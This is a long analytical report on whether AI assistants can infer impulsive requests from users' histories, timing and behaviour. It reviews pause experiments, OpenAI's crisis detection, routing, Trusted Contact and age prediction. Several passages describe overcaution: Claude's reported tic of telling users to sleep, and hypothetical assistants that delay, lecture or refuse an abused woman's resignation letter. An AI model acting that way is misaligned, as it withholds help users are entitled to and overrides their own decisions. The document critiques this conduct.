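Some of the error may come from the questionnaires. Tieleman and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check 750 transcripts for passages that contradicted the user's answers, such as mention of a sleep problem the user had denied. It found direct contradictions of the overall score in 10.1% of transcripts, and in a third of the transcripts from users who reported minimal symptoms. Claude may have misread some people, but labels that users supply themselves evidently contain errors too.

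### Change within one person

A system can predict people's states fairly well by learning what each person is usually like. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language* (2026) forecasts mental health from smartphone data. Giving its deep-learning models information about which user each record came from raised their macro F1 scores by 0.29 or more. Some of that gain may come from the models memorizing which users usually have severe symptoms. Adding a user identifier to a language model's prompt did not help, because an identifier alone contains no information about the person's past.

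An assistant's harder task is to notice when someone differs from their usual self. Two 2026 studies used records in which American service workers repeatedly wrote about how they felt and rated their own valence and arousal. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that was given 15 earlier entries with the writers' ratings. The model's valence estimates correlated with the user's ratings at 0.647 when the entries came from the same user and at 0.629 when they came from other people. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 0.59 points with the user's own entries and 0.69 with other people's. A different selection of other people's entries gave a correlation of 0.657, so personal history did not clearly help the model rank moods. It seems to have helped more to estimate each person's usual mood.

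One user wrote "Happy, Excited, Motivation, Energy, Mindful" but rated their valence exactly in the middle of the scale. The model predicted the highest possible valence without that user's history but gave the right answer with it, because the user had often described a middling mood in cheerful words. Similarly, an assistant could learn that a particular user writes tersely even when calm.

These histories included the user's own ratings, which an assistant usually lacks. In another version, the model's estimates gradually replaced those ratings, and the average valence error rose from 0.59 to 0.64. Hryhoryeva and colleagues suspect that errors accumulated as the model learned from its own guesses. The difference is small, but it supports the rule in OpenAI's Model Spec that a model should keep what a user said separate from what it has inferred.

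Noor, Latif and colleagues (2026), in *From Affect Prediction to Affect Forecasting*, tried to predict how a person's mood would change by their next entry. A model that included the text reached correlations of 0.316 for valence and 0.284 for arousal. A baseline that used only the person's previous rating did much better, at 0.615 and 0.670.

The baseline's success is less impressive than it looks because it mostly reflects moods returning to their usual level. Someone who has just given the highest rating can only stay there or go down. Even if all ratings were independent draws from one distribution, the previous rating would predict the next change with a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The test also included only 46 people. An assistant could reasonably expect an unusually bad mood to ease, but it could not infer from this whether a user who wants to resign will still want to afterwards.

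Impulsiveness may depend even less on who the person is. *Intraindividual Variability in Adolescent Impulsivity* cites studies of adults in which 56% to 65% of the variation in impulsivity was within people, from one day or moment to another, compared with 24% for depressive symptoms in Bu and colleagues' data. The studies used different questionnaires and timescales, and some of the variation within people is measurement error. Still, the contrast suggests that a user's history is better evidence of a lasting condition than of whether today's request is impulsive. An assistant that stored "impulsive" as a fact about a user would be wrong on many days.

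### What an assistant could take from a history

Without a direct test, the case for using conversation history depends on what the history could contain and whether that would justify the loss of privacy from keeping it.

A user's history could provide a baseline for when they usually write, so that a message at 1:40 a.m. would not look unusual from a nurse who works nights. But an unusual hour does not make a request impulsive. A nurse who has just moved from day shifts to nights will look unusual until the baseline adjusts, and so will a Londoner in Tokyo whose account is still on London time.

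Repeated requests are informative if the assistant also considers their timing. The dates would show that a man asks for a resignation letter every Sunday night and on no other day, and his later messages might show that he was still in the job and had no plans to leave. But another user who asks for the letter three times may only be revising the wording.

Plans the user mentioned earlier are probably the most useful part of a history, because they are direct evidence of prior thought. If the nurse told the assistant in March that she would resign after her last late shift, that explains both the hour and the deadline. This inference requires that the same person wrote both messages. Suppose the cheerful man shares an account with his partner, who has spent weeks planning her own resignation. The assistant could mistake her planning for his and assume he has thought his request through,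 when he has not thought about his residence permit.

Plans also go out of date. Suppose the doctor who decided to stay had told the assistant so, and then asks it for a resignation letter after a terrible shift. Reminding her of her decision would help if she had forgotten her reasons for staying. But she may have reconsidered since then, perhaps after a long talk with a colleague that the assistant knows nothing about. The assistant could mention the earlier decision and ask whether anything has changed, but it should not assume that decision is what she really wants.

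## Field experiments that ask people to pause

An assistant can also learn about a request by asking the user to pause before it responds. Kleinberg and colleagues proposed something similar for platforms, which would suggest a break and see who leaves. If many users withdraw or revise their requests after a pause, some of those requests were probably impulsive. Each user's response to the pause can serve as a label, so nobody has to judge the user's emotions, and a company could collect millions of these labels.

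Most of the evidence comes from social media and phone apps, which have used pauses for years.

### Twitter's prompt to reconsider

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a randomised experiment, run from February to April 2021, on 219,052 Twitter users who had written at least one offensive reply in English. When a user tried to post a reply, a classifier built on BERT, an early language model, scored it for threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks. If the score passed a threshold, users in the treatment group saw a prompt that showed their text again and let them send, edit or delete it. They saw at most two prompts a day, and the control group saw none.

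The classifier was usually right when it flagged a reply as offensive. Before the experiment, annotators labelled 1,929 of the flagged replies, and a majority of annotators rated 95% of them toxic. But Katsaros and colleagues wanted to reach people posting in a "hot state", and the annotators didn't judge whether the writers were in one. A toxic reply isn't enough to show this, because people can also plan insults in advance.

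The table shows what happened after the prompts. The breakdown of revisions is approximate because it comes from a hand-checked sample of 100.

| Response | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Sent unchanged | 69% |
| Cancelled | 9% |
| Revised to be less offensive | 8% |
| Revised but equally offensive | 13% |
| Revised to be more offensive | 1% |

In 23 of the 100 revisions, the user changed nothing of substance, and in 18 they only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. Only about 17% of prompts led to a cancelled or milder reply. If Twitter had counted every edit, it would have concluded that 31% of prompts changed someone's mind.

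Over the six weeks, people in the treatment group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group (5.80 per person against 6.20). Their total number of replies did not fall, so the prompt doesn't seem to have driven them away from conversations. They also wrote fewer replies that qualified for a prompt (1.94 per person against 2.06), and 12.9% fewer of them wrote five or more. They may have become more careful, and they may also have learned which words set off the prompt, as some of PAIR's users learned how to phrase their messages.

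Katsaros and colleagues also expected people in the treatment group to delete fewer tweets afterwards, because they would post fewer that they regretted. Deletions did not fall (18.02 per person against 17.96), but the comparison was too imprecise to show whether the prompt prevented impulsive posts. People in the treatment group cancelled or softened an average of about 0.33 replies each. Even if they would otherwise have deleted all of those, deletions would have fallen by only 0.33 per person, which is less than the standard error of 0.41.

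### A delay, a message and a way out

The app one sec interrupts people when they try to open apps they have chosen in advance, such as Instagram. It shows a message, makes them wait a few seconds and then lets them continue or give up. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) reports that 280 people who used it for six weeks gave up on 36% of their attempts to open a chosen app.

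To find out which part of the interruption made the difference, Grüning and colleagues tested the parts separately in an online experiment with 500 people, using viral video clips. The option to dismiss a clip reduced viewing the most. The delay also reduced it, but the message encouraging people to deliberate did not.

If people gave up mainly because they had stopped to think, the message should have helped. The button may instead have given people who opened the app out of habit an easy way to leave, and it may also have suggested that giving up was the expected choice. If an assistant added a "save for tomorrow" button to every resignation letter, many people might press it, including some who had already thought the decision through.

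In *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) analysed 1.3 million interruptions from 1,039 existing one sec users, who had used the app for 13.4 weeks on average. These users gave up on 33% of their attempts to open an app, but that share fell over time, as did the number of attempts.

Users explained the falling share in different ways. One said they used to open apps mindlessly but now usually had an objective. Another had got used to the wait, which no longer stopped them as often. The logs would look much the same whether users had become more deliberate or the pause had become less effective. The study is also weak evidence of how people would react to a pause they hadn't asked for, because everyone had chosen to install one sec and there was no control group.

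### What a withdrawal can show

To infer impulsiveness from withdrawals, a developer needs to know how people react to the pause when their request is considered. Let i be the share of requests that are impulsive, a the share of those that people withdraw or soften after a pause, and b the same share for considered requests. Then

share withdrawn or softened = i × a + (1 − i) × b

In the Twitter experiment, this share was about 17%. If people changed half of the impulsive replies and none of the considered ones (b = 0), then 34% of the flagged replies were impulsive. If they instead changed 80% of impulsive replies and 10% of considered ones, then 10% of the flagged replies were impulsive, and more than half of the changed replies were considered. The result is also possible if none were impulsive and people changed 17% of considered replies. Random assignment shows that the prompt changed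 what people did, but not which of these explanations is right.

Katsaros and colleagues did not ask users why they sent, revised or cancelled their replies. A user might have toned down an insult to avoid trouble, suspecting that Twitter had flagged their account, or might just have found the extra step annoying. According to *Gradual Interventions* (2026), people often dismiss timers, disable reminders or abandon lockout apps because they feel overly controlled.

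Responses to repeated prompts also suggest that cancelling is not a reliable sign of impulsiveness. Users cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt and fewer at each later one, probably because the prompt had lost its novelty and not because their later replies were more considered. People who routinely wrote offensive replies were also as likely to cancel at the first prompt as people who wrote only one, which is surprising if the prompt mainly catches rare lapses.

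In the resignation letter example, the label could be wrong in either direction. Suppose the assistant asks whether the user wants the letter tonight or in the morning. The nurse who decided in March might find the question irritating, close the conversation and write the letter herself, and the assistant would count her withdrawn request as impulsive. The cheerful man would answer "tonight, please", because nothing in the question reminds him of his residence permit, and the assistant would count his request as considered. Asking "Does anything else depend on this job?" would probably help him more than a delay.

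A trial could reduce these errors by randomly showing some users a neutral interruption of the same length, such as a loading screen, instead of the prompt to pause, and by asking everyone the next day what they had taken into account. If more users withdrew after the prompt than after the loading screen, the wait alone would not explain the difference. The next day's answers would help show how many of those who withdrew, and how many of those who went ahead, had overlooked something.

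### When regret arrives

Some people who go ahead after a pause will regret it later. Manya Sleeper and colleagues (2013) surveyed 1,221 Twitter users about tweets or in-person remarks they regretted. People often regretted criticising others in both settings, but regrets about venting or revealing too much were more common for tweets. They were also slower to realise they regretted a tweet and to try to repair the damage, perhaps because they couldn't see anyone's reaction. People also can't see reactions during a pause of a few seconds, because it ends before any could arrive.

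Wang, Leon and colleagues collected similar accounts from Facebook users for *From Facebook Regrets to Facebook Privacy Nudges* (2013). In a survey that did not select for regret, 66 of 321 people (21%) said they had regretted a post on a social network. Many described posting in anger, but one person was happy about a new relationship and announced it, and disapproving parents found out. A check for anger would not have flagged this person or the cheerful man.

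Other regrets had little to do with haste. One woman uploaded a private video by accident and found out the next day from the comments. Another person posted about their religious beliefs, and people who disagreed left bad reviews of that person's business. The person may have thought that post through carefully, so luck would affect a count of later regrets, just as it affects delayed endorsement.

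Wang and colleagues then tested a pause on 21 Facebook users for three weeks, delaying each post and showing users who might see it. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on posting in the logs, but concluded that the pause had helped some participants. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Pauses triggered by the hour

Gmail tried a pause based on the time of day in October 2008. The feature, Mail Goggles, made people solve a few simple maths problems after they clicked send. Gmail engineer Jon Perlow (2008) described this as a way to verify that they were in "the right state of mind". Users had to turn it on themselves and could change its hours. The student newspaper Daily Bruin (2008) reported that, by default, it was active from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. at weekends and set five problems with a 60-second limit.

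Google does not appear to have published any outcome data, so we don't know whether Mail Goggles prevented regretted emails or only delayed them. Arithmetic is also a better test of alertness or sobriety than of whether someone has thought a decision through. The nurse might fail the test after a long shift, even though she made her decision in March. The cheerful man would pass if he had drunk nothing at dinner, and he wouldn't see the test if he wrote on a Tuesday.

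A rule based on the time of day at least needs the correct time. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, May 2026) describes complaints that Claude was telling users to get some rest, sometimes repeatedly. Some users found this thoughtful and others found it annoying. One wrote that it often happened at about 8:30 in the morning. An Anthropic employee called the behaviour "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix. Nobody has established why Claude did this, so it is not evidence about a deliberately designed pause, but it does show that a suggestion to wait until morning can come at the wrong time.

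### Trials with chatbots

No published trial appears to test whether a pause, a clarifying question or a break reminder leads chatbot users to withdraw impulsive requests.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness, and the effect was still there two weeks after people resumed using AI. But giving up an assistant for two weeks is very different from waiting before one request, and the trial didn't examine whether people had thought their requests through.

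Shorter interruptions can also burden people. In Chen and colleagues' *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), 24 people wrote with chatbots that slowed, limited or redirected each exchange in one of six ways. All six increased people's workload and the time they took, but also their sense that the text was their own. The same constraint could help or hinder people depending on what they were trying to do. The study was about overreliance on AI in writing, but an assistant that asked questions before drafting every letter might have similarly mixed effects.

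### Inferred, universal and user-chosen pauses

Twitter showed its prompt only to people whose replies a classifier had flagged. This spares most users the interruption, but the results don't cover replies that the classifier missed or show whether people are more likely to reconsider flagged replies than others. A developer could test this by showing the same prompt on a random sample of unflagged messages. If people withdrew or softened 17% of the flagged messages and 5% of the others, the classifier would be finding messages that people are more willing to reconsider. If both figures were 17%, it would be no better at finding them than choosing messages at random.

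Showing a pause to everybody avoids singling anyone out. In *ChatGPT will now remind teens to take breaks*, Priyadarshini (July 2026) reported that OpenAI was adding break reminders for teenagers, which go to an age group rather than to people who seem upset. A universal pause before each request wouldn't require guessing anyone's mood either, but most people who saw it wouldn't need it. If responses faded as they did on Twitter, the people who saw the pause most often would also be the least likely to reconsider when it mattered.

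A pause that the user chose in advance has a different justification, because the user has already said when they want one. In July, Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) announced settings that let people choose quiet hours or ask for a reminder after a certain amount of use. Anyone who opens Claude during their quiet hours sees a reminder and can click "Continue", according to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*. The nurse could set quiet hours for the daytime, when she sleeps, so Claude would not have to work out her shifts. Anthropic has published no results on whether these settings change what people do.

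Some evidence suggests that choosing their own limits helps people use their phones less. The news site ScienceAlert describes an experiment in which people who picked their own goals for reducing phone use cut their screen time by 49 minutes a day, compared with 23 minutes for people whose goals were assigned. A control group's screen time rose by 11 minutes. Over the following 28 days, without incentives, the reductions shrank to about 16 and 11 minutes. The experiment tested daily limits rather than pauses, so the advantage might not carry over to a single request to pause.

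People also switch off limits they chose themselves. Among the users Haliburton and colleagues studied, 27% stopped using one sec for more than two days at least once. These breaks were most likely to start on a Friday. Some users exempted particular apps for practical reasons. One left Snapchat out because they needed to open it quickly to take a snapshot.

Quiet hours apply to the whole conversation, so someone asking for a packing list sees the same reminder as someone resigning. A narrower instruction, such as "Hold any email to my employer until 9 a.m.", would target the decision the user is worried about. The doctor who had decided to stay might well set up this kind of instruction, because she knows what she is like after a terrible shift. The cheerful man would have no reason to, since he had never thought about resigning until he read the article.

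## Detection systems in use

OpenAI already changes how ChatGPT responds to some users based on what its software infers about them. The systems it has described look for signs of a mental health crisis, emotional dependence on the chatbot, planned violence or an age under 18. OpenAI doesn't present any of them as a detector of impulsive requests, but such a detector would also have to find a small number of cases among many users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week, and very few of them are in a crisis when they write.

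### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three groups.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The groups overlap. In the second row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. For emotional attachment, OpenAI looks for people who may be attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

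If the share is still 0.15%, as it was in October 2025, it amounts to 1.5 million of a billion weekly users. These people are a tiny fraction of all users, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the unsafe conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can produce mostly false positives.

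The footnote doesn't give the precision or sensitivity OpenAI accepted, which makes the estimates hard to interpret. For example, a detector might catch 80% of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flag 0.11% of everyone else. If the true share of such users were 0.05%, the detector would correctly flag 0.04% of all users and wrongly flag 0.11%, for a total of 0.15%, three times the true share. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but it doesn't explain how, and it warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly.

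OpenAI also tested how its models respond to more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. The share of replies that met its standards rose from 27% to 92% after an update to GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded the replies, and the tests concentrated on cases that earlier models had handled badly. The 92% is therefore weak evidence of how often ChatGPT treats someone as being in crisis when they are fine. Clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the replies they judged, so the standard for a good reply is partly a matter of opinion.

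### Routing and safety summaries

Changing which model answers is one of the mildest ways a company can respond to a flag. By October 2025, OpenAI had begun moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Its earlier announcement, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, gave the example of moving a conversation involving acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering.

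If the system routes a user by mistake, the user may get a slower or more cautious answer, but no one else hears about it. Because this error does so little harm, routing can be worthwhile even when most flags are wrong. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how often routing happens or is unnecessary.

Routing depends on what the system notices in a single conversation, but some warning signs are spread over several conversations. Someone might tell ChatGPT on Monday that they want to die and ask an ordinary-sounding question about a medicine on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, a feature for such cases. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short note about the earlier conversation, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time. ChatGPT uses the note only if it is relevant to a serious safety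 concern. ChatGPT can then withhold dangerous details, try to calm the situation or suggest safer alternatives.

In OpenAI's tests of risk that emerged across several conversations, the rate of safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within single long conversations, the improvements were 50% and 16%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so we don't know how many failures remain. A 50% improvement could be an increase from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

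The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average could mean that most summaries contained a trivial inaccuracy, or that 78% were perfect and 22% scored only 2. The second possibility would be much more worrying because a mistake in a summary can affect later conversations. A summary can also be accurate but misleading, such as "asked about hiding suicidal plans" when a novelist asked how a character might hide a plan to kill himself.

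OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with the summaries and those written without them. This suggests the feature does little harm in ordinary conversations, but a sample of everyday chats would probably include few people like the novelist.

Safety summaries are the closest of OpenAI's systems to what an assistant would need for the resignation email, because they use earlier conversations to interpret a later request. But they cover only self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI may add biology and cyber safety. To recognise the nurse's plan from March, OpenAI would also have to keep notes on ordinary plans, which would mean holding information about far more people.

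### Alerts to other people

Some flags lead OpenAI to contact a person the user has chosen. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adult users name another adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them.

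A small team of trained people then reviews the case, and OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a brief notice that self-harm came up and encourages them to check in. The notice includes no transcript. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), parents who have linked their account to their teenager's can receive alerts about acute distress after human review. When the concern is violence against others, reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the account or send the case for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk. Users can appeal a ban.

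A hypothetical example shows how much human review can improve precision. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 1,200 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so its precision is 11%. If reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and dismiss 95% of the false ones, 1,080 correct alerts and 499 false ones remain, and precision rises to 68%. Sensitivity falls to 72% because reviewers dismiss 120 people who needed help, and they never see the 300 the detector missed. Reviewers also see only the text and the account's behaviour, so they may misread the same people as the software.

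Outside tests suggest that the alerts miss some serious cases. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, October 2026) reported tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. One tester pretended to be 13 on a new account linked to a parent's and talked for 15 minutes about harming herself. In a 30-minute conversation on another account, she said she needed a plan to end her life. Neither conversation led to an alert, nor did an hour of talk about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder.

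A handful of staged conversations is too few to establish the system's sensitivity, and it is unclear whether the software missed them or reviewers dismissed them. But the conversations contained explicit statements, which should be easier to detect than the mood behind a terse request. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) describes a later study by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which parental alerts varied across four countries.

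OpenAI made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Rijo points out that the company gave no baseline. There is also no error rate, and the count does not show how many of the people referred were planning violence.

Trusted Contact is also limited because users have to find it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported in September that a new user received no prompt to set it up. When she asked about it in voice mode, where the feature wasn't available, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

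Even so, choosing a contact in advance, like setting quiet hours, lets users decide while they are thinking clearly. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in focus groups who have had suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt wanted to be able to choose someone this way for times when they weren't thinking clearly. OpenAI still has to detect the crisis, but the user has already chosen whom to notify.

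### Recognising distress and responding to it

A system can recognise that someone is in trouble and still respond badly. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, measured recognition and response separately. It tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and, for each conversation, finalised a list of what a good reply should do. The lists covered seven areas, including recognising the crisis, calming the situation and directing the user to help.

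Three language models judged whether each reply met each criterion. They agreed with individual clinicians slightly more (a kappa of 0.73) than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.64). With the criteria weighted by importance, the median score among the tested models was 71.4% and the best was 88.4%. The median was 82.5% for recognising the crisis but only 46.0% for calming the situation.

Rein and colleagues then looked only at conversations in which a model met every recognition criterion. In 35.3% of these, the reply missed at least one step that clinicians had specified for directing the user to help, such as naming a particular crisis service. The figure was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

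When models missed one of these steps, they usually still offered a route to human help. In a sample of 200 such conversations, they offered some route to another person in 94.5% and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. If that sample is representative, models offered no route to human help in about 2% of all conversations where they fully recognised the crisis.

Better detection wouldn't necessarily fix the missing steps. The researchers showed 22 of the models their own incomplete replies, each next to a reply that met the missed criterion. For criteria carrying 85% of the lost marks, the models could identify the compliant reply when given the criterion, but did not choose it as the better message without the criterion. The researchers leave open whether the models or the clinicians were right. Similarly, an assistant could correctly recognize that a resignation request is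 impulsive and still handle it badly, for example by lecturing the user.

One model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, including 34.2% of those in which the user became increasingly agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. This can happen when a filter reacts to emotion instead of danger. A screen for anger would make the same kind of mistake with the resignation letters.

Every DistressBench user is in some kind of crisis, so the benchmark can't measure how often models detect a crisis where there is none. Clinicians also agreed least about recognition when judging individual replies (75.1%), partly because they hadn't settled whether a reply must name the user's distress or could show awareness of it in other ways. The conversations are simulated and in English, and the criteria assume American crisis services.

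Other tests suggest that models do worse when the signs are less clear. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent research organisation, published an evaluation of 77 model variants in over 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2026) also reported that all the models tested handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly. Signs of impulsiveness would usually be even more ambiguous, since a request for a resignation letter, for example, is ordinary in itself.

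### Predicting age from hours and history

OpenAI's clearest use of time of day and a user's history is to estimate age. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, January 2026) said a model would consider how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how their usage changes over time and their stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. A prediction can change later, and it can override the date of birth the user gave.

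Since August, OpenAI's estimate of a user's age has determined who gets a separate version of ChatGPT. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI was rolling out the teen version to every user under 18 it could detect. This version limits material such as graphic violence, romantic roleplay and unhealthy dieting advice. If OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it applies the teenage protections, so it misses fewer teenagers but restricts more adults.

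Age prediction also comes closest of these systems to judging impulsiveness. OpenAI justifies the restrictions partly by citing differences in teenagers' impulse control. But it applies them by age group without estimating how carefully any one person has thought, so they cover a cautious 17-year-old but not the cheerful man.

This method suits age better than it would suit impulsiveness because age changes slowly. Months of conversations can provide evidence of a user's age, whereas an impulse may last an hour. Mistakes are still possible, since a nurse on night shifts who sleeps through school hours and writes in the evening might be active at much the same times as a pupil, although OpenAI doesn't publish how much weight it gives each signal.

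The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be 12 million people. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The 12% figure may no longer be accurate, since OpenAI has continued to refine the model.

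The system also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teenage version, some of whom worried that correcting the mistake would compromise their privacy. Neither the article nor OpenAI's descriptions of the system include the rate of this error. The table shows why that rate matters. It assumes a billion weekly users, of whom 100 million are under 18, and a system that correctly identifies 88% of those minors. The error rates for adults are invented.

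| Adults wrongly classed as minors | Number of adults affected | Share of flagged users who are minors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 91% |
| 5% | 45 million | 66% |
| 12% | 108 million | 45% |

An adult the system has moved to the teenage version can appeal through the account settings. OpenAI sends the user to Persona, an outside company, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or, in some countries, both. Persona deletes these within seven days and tells OpenAI only the user's date of birth or estimated age. If Persona confirms the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting their age.

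OpenAI also learns about some of its mistakes from appeals. Adults who want the full version have a reason to appeal, but a 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult has good reason not to report the error. Appeals also miss wrongly restricted adults who don't mind the restrictions or don't want to send a stranger their photograph.

A user whose request is wrongly flagged as impulsive has no comparable way to appeal. The nurse can prove her age with a passport, but no document would prove that she made up her mind in March. She could only tell the assistant, which would have to decide whether to believe her. This is a good reason for the assistant to ask her before acting on a flag.

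### What gambling records can predict

Online gambling companies were monitoring their customers' accounts for signs of harm long before chatbots became popular. Their records are unusually detailed because they include the time and amount of every deposit and bet.

In *Using machine learning to retrospectively predict self-reported gambling problems in Quebec* (2023), William Spencer Murch and colleagues tested how much account records reveal about gambling problems. They surveyed 9,145 adults who had bet real money on the site run by Loto-Québec, the province's public lottery company. Participants completed the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a questionnaire about the past year, and gave access to their account data for the same period. The researchers derived 144 variables from the account data, covering transactions, betting behaviour, demographics and use of the site's responsible-gambling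 tools.

The best model had an AUROC of 0.84 for identifying people at moderate to high risk and 0.83 for those at high risk. The most important variables included how often people bet, how much their betting varied and how often they returned to the site. This was a research model, so the figures don't show how well gambling companies' own systems work.

The result is much better than the AUROC of 0.591 that Sehgal and colleagues obtained when they used the language in ChatGPT histories to identify people with depressive symptoms. One likely reason is that a betting account records the behaviour that causes the harm, whereas people with depressive symptoms use ChatGPT mostly for other things. For the same reason, an assistant's records might reveal heavy dependence on the assistant more reliably than they reveal haste in a decision about work.

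Even an AUROC of 0.84 leaves many errors. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that makes the two error rates equal would give a sensitivity and specificity of about 76%. If 5% of customers were at risk, only about 14% of those flagged would be at risk. That level of accuracy could justify sending a message about spending limits but would be a poor basis for closing accounts.

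The model also estimates problem gambling over months, rather than how much thought went into a particular bet. Someone with a serious gambling problem may plan a bet all week, and someone who gambles twice a year may bet on a whim.

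## Harms when a user is misread

Suppose the person who writes "Write my resignation email, I'm sending it tonight" is a woman leaving an abusive partner who knows where she works. She has spent four months planning the move with a women's refuge, and a friend is keeping her documents. She writes at 1:40 a.m. because he is asleep, keeps the message short in case he wakes up, and has deleted her earlier conversations because he checks her phone. These precautions make her planned resignation look impulsive.

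When a woman asks for help with a letter so she can leave a controlling partner that night, an assistant that treats her request as impulsive might tell her to sleep on it, write a vague letter without a leaving date, or refuse to write one. Her partner will be awake in the morning, so even a short delay could make her miss the night she chose. Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues (2003) found that a woman's risk of being killed rises sharply when she leaves a highly controlling partner, so the timing matters. The assistant would also be doubting her word about her own decision, as her partner may have done for years. An alert could be worse than a delay, because if she had once named him as her Trusted Contact, and OpenAI's software and reviewers took "I can't go on like this" as a sign of self-harm, the alert would go to him.

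Now suppose the same request comes from a man in a manic episode, a period of unusually high mood and energy in which people often sleep little and overestimate their abilities. He attaches a twelve-page plan for a restaurant chain, with a budget, a timetable and answers to likely objections. He wrote it over three nights with hardly any sleep, and he intends to borrow against his house. His last two episodes ended in debt, which would be enough to stop him if he were well. He hasn't thought about that, so his request is impulsive despite all the planning.

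A man in a manic episode might send an assistant a long, orderly plan for a restaurant, with reasons for each step. An assistant that took length, order and stated reasons as signs of reflection would write the email he asked for, and perhaps his loan application too. He could be repaying the loan for years after the episode ended. Order is especially weak evidence if a chatbot helped write the plan. Psychiatric Times (2025) collected reports of chatbots strengthening grandiose beliefs, including one from a woman who said a chatbot had helped her develop elaborate delusions. But the same man could plan a restaurant carefully between episodes, and an assistant that treated his ambition as a symptom would then make the opposite mistake.

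### False alarms and unwanted interventions

Reported cases show what happens when a system misjudges a user, and whether it misread the user's state or responded badly to it. They rarely show how carefully the user had thought about a request, so they mostly illustrate other kinds of misjudgment.

ChatGPT's age prediction can mistakenly place adults in the teenage version. This can happen even to someone who has used the adult version before, because OpenAI updates its predictions over time. The account stays active, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. However, OpenAI's help page warned that some people could see the verification option without being eligible to use it. TechRadar notes that YouTube and Instagram have faced similar complaints from adults.

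The dispute over rerouting is harder to classify. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI began testing its routing of sensitive messages in September 2025, ChatGPT didn't notify users that it had switched models. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* described paying users who were angry about losing the model they had chosen.

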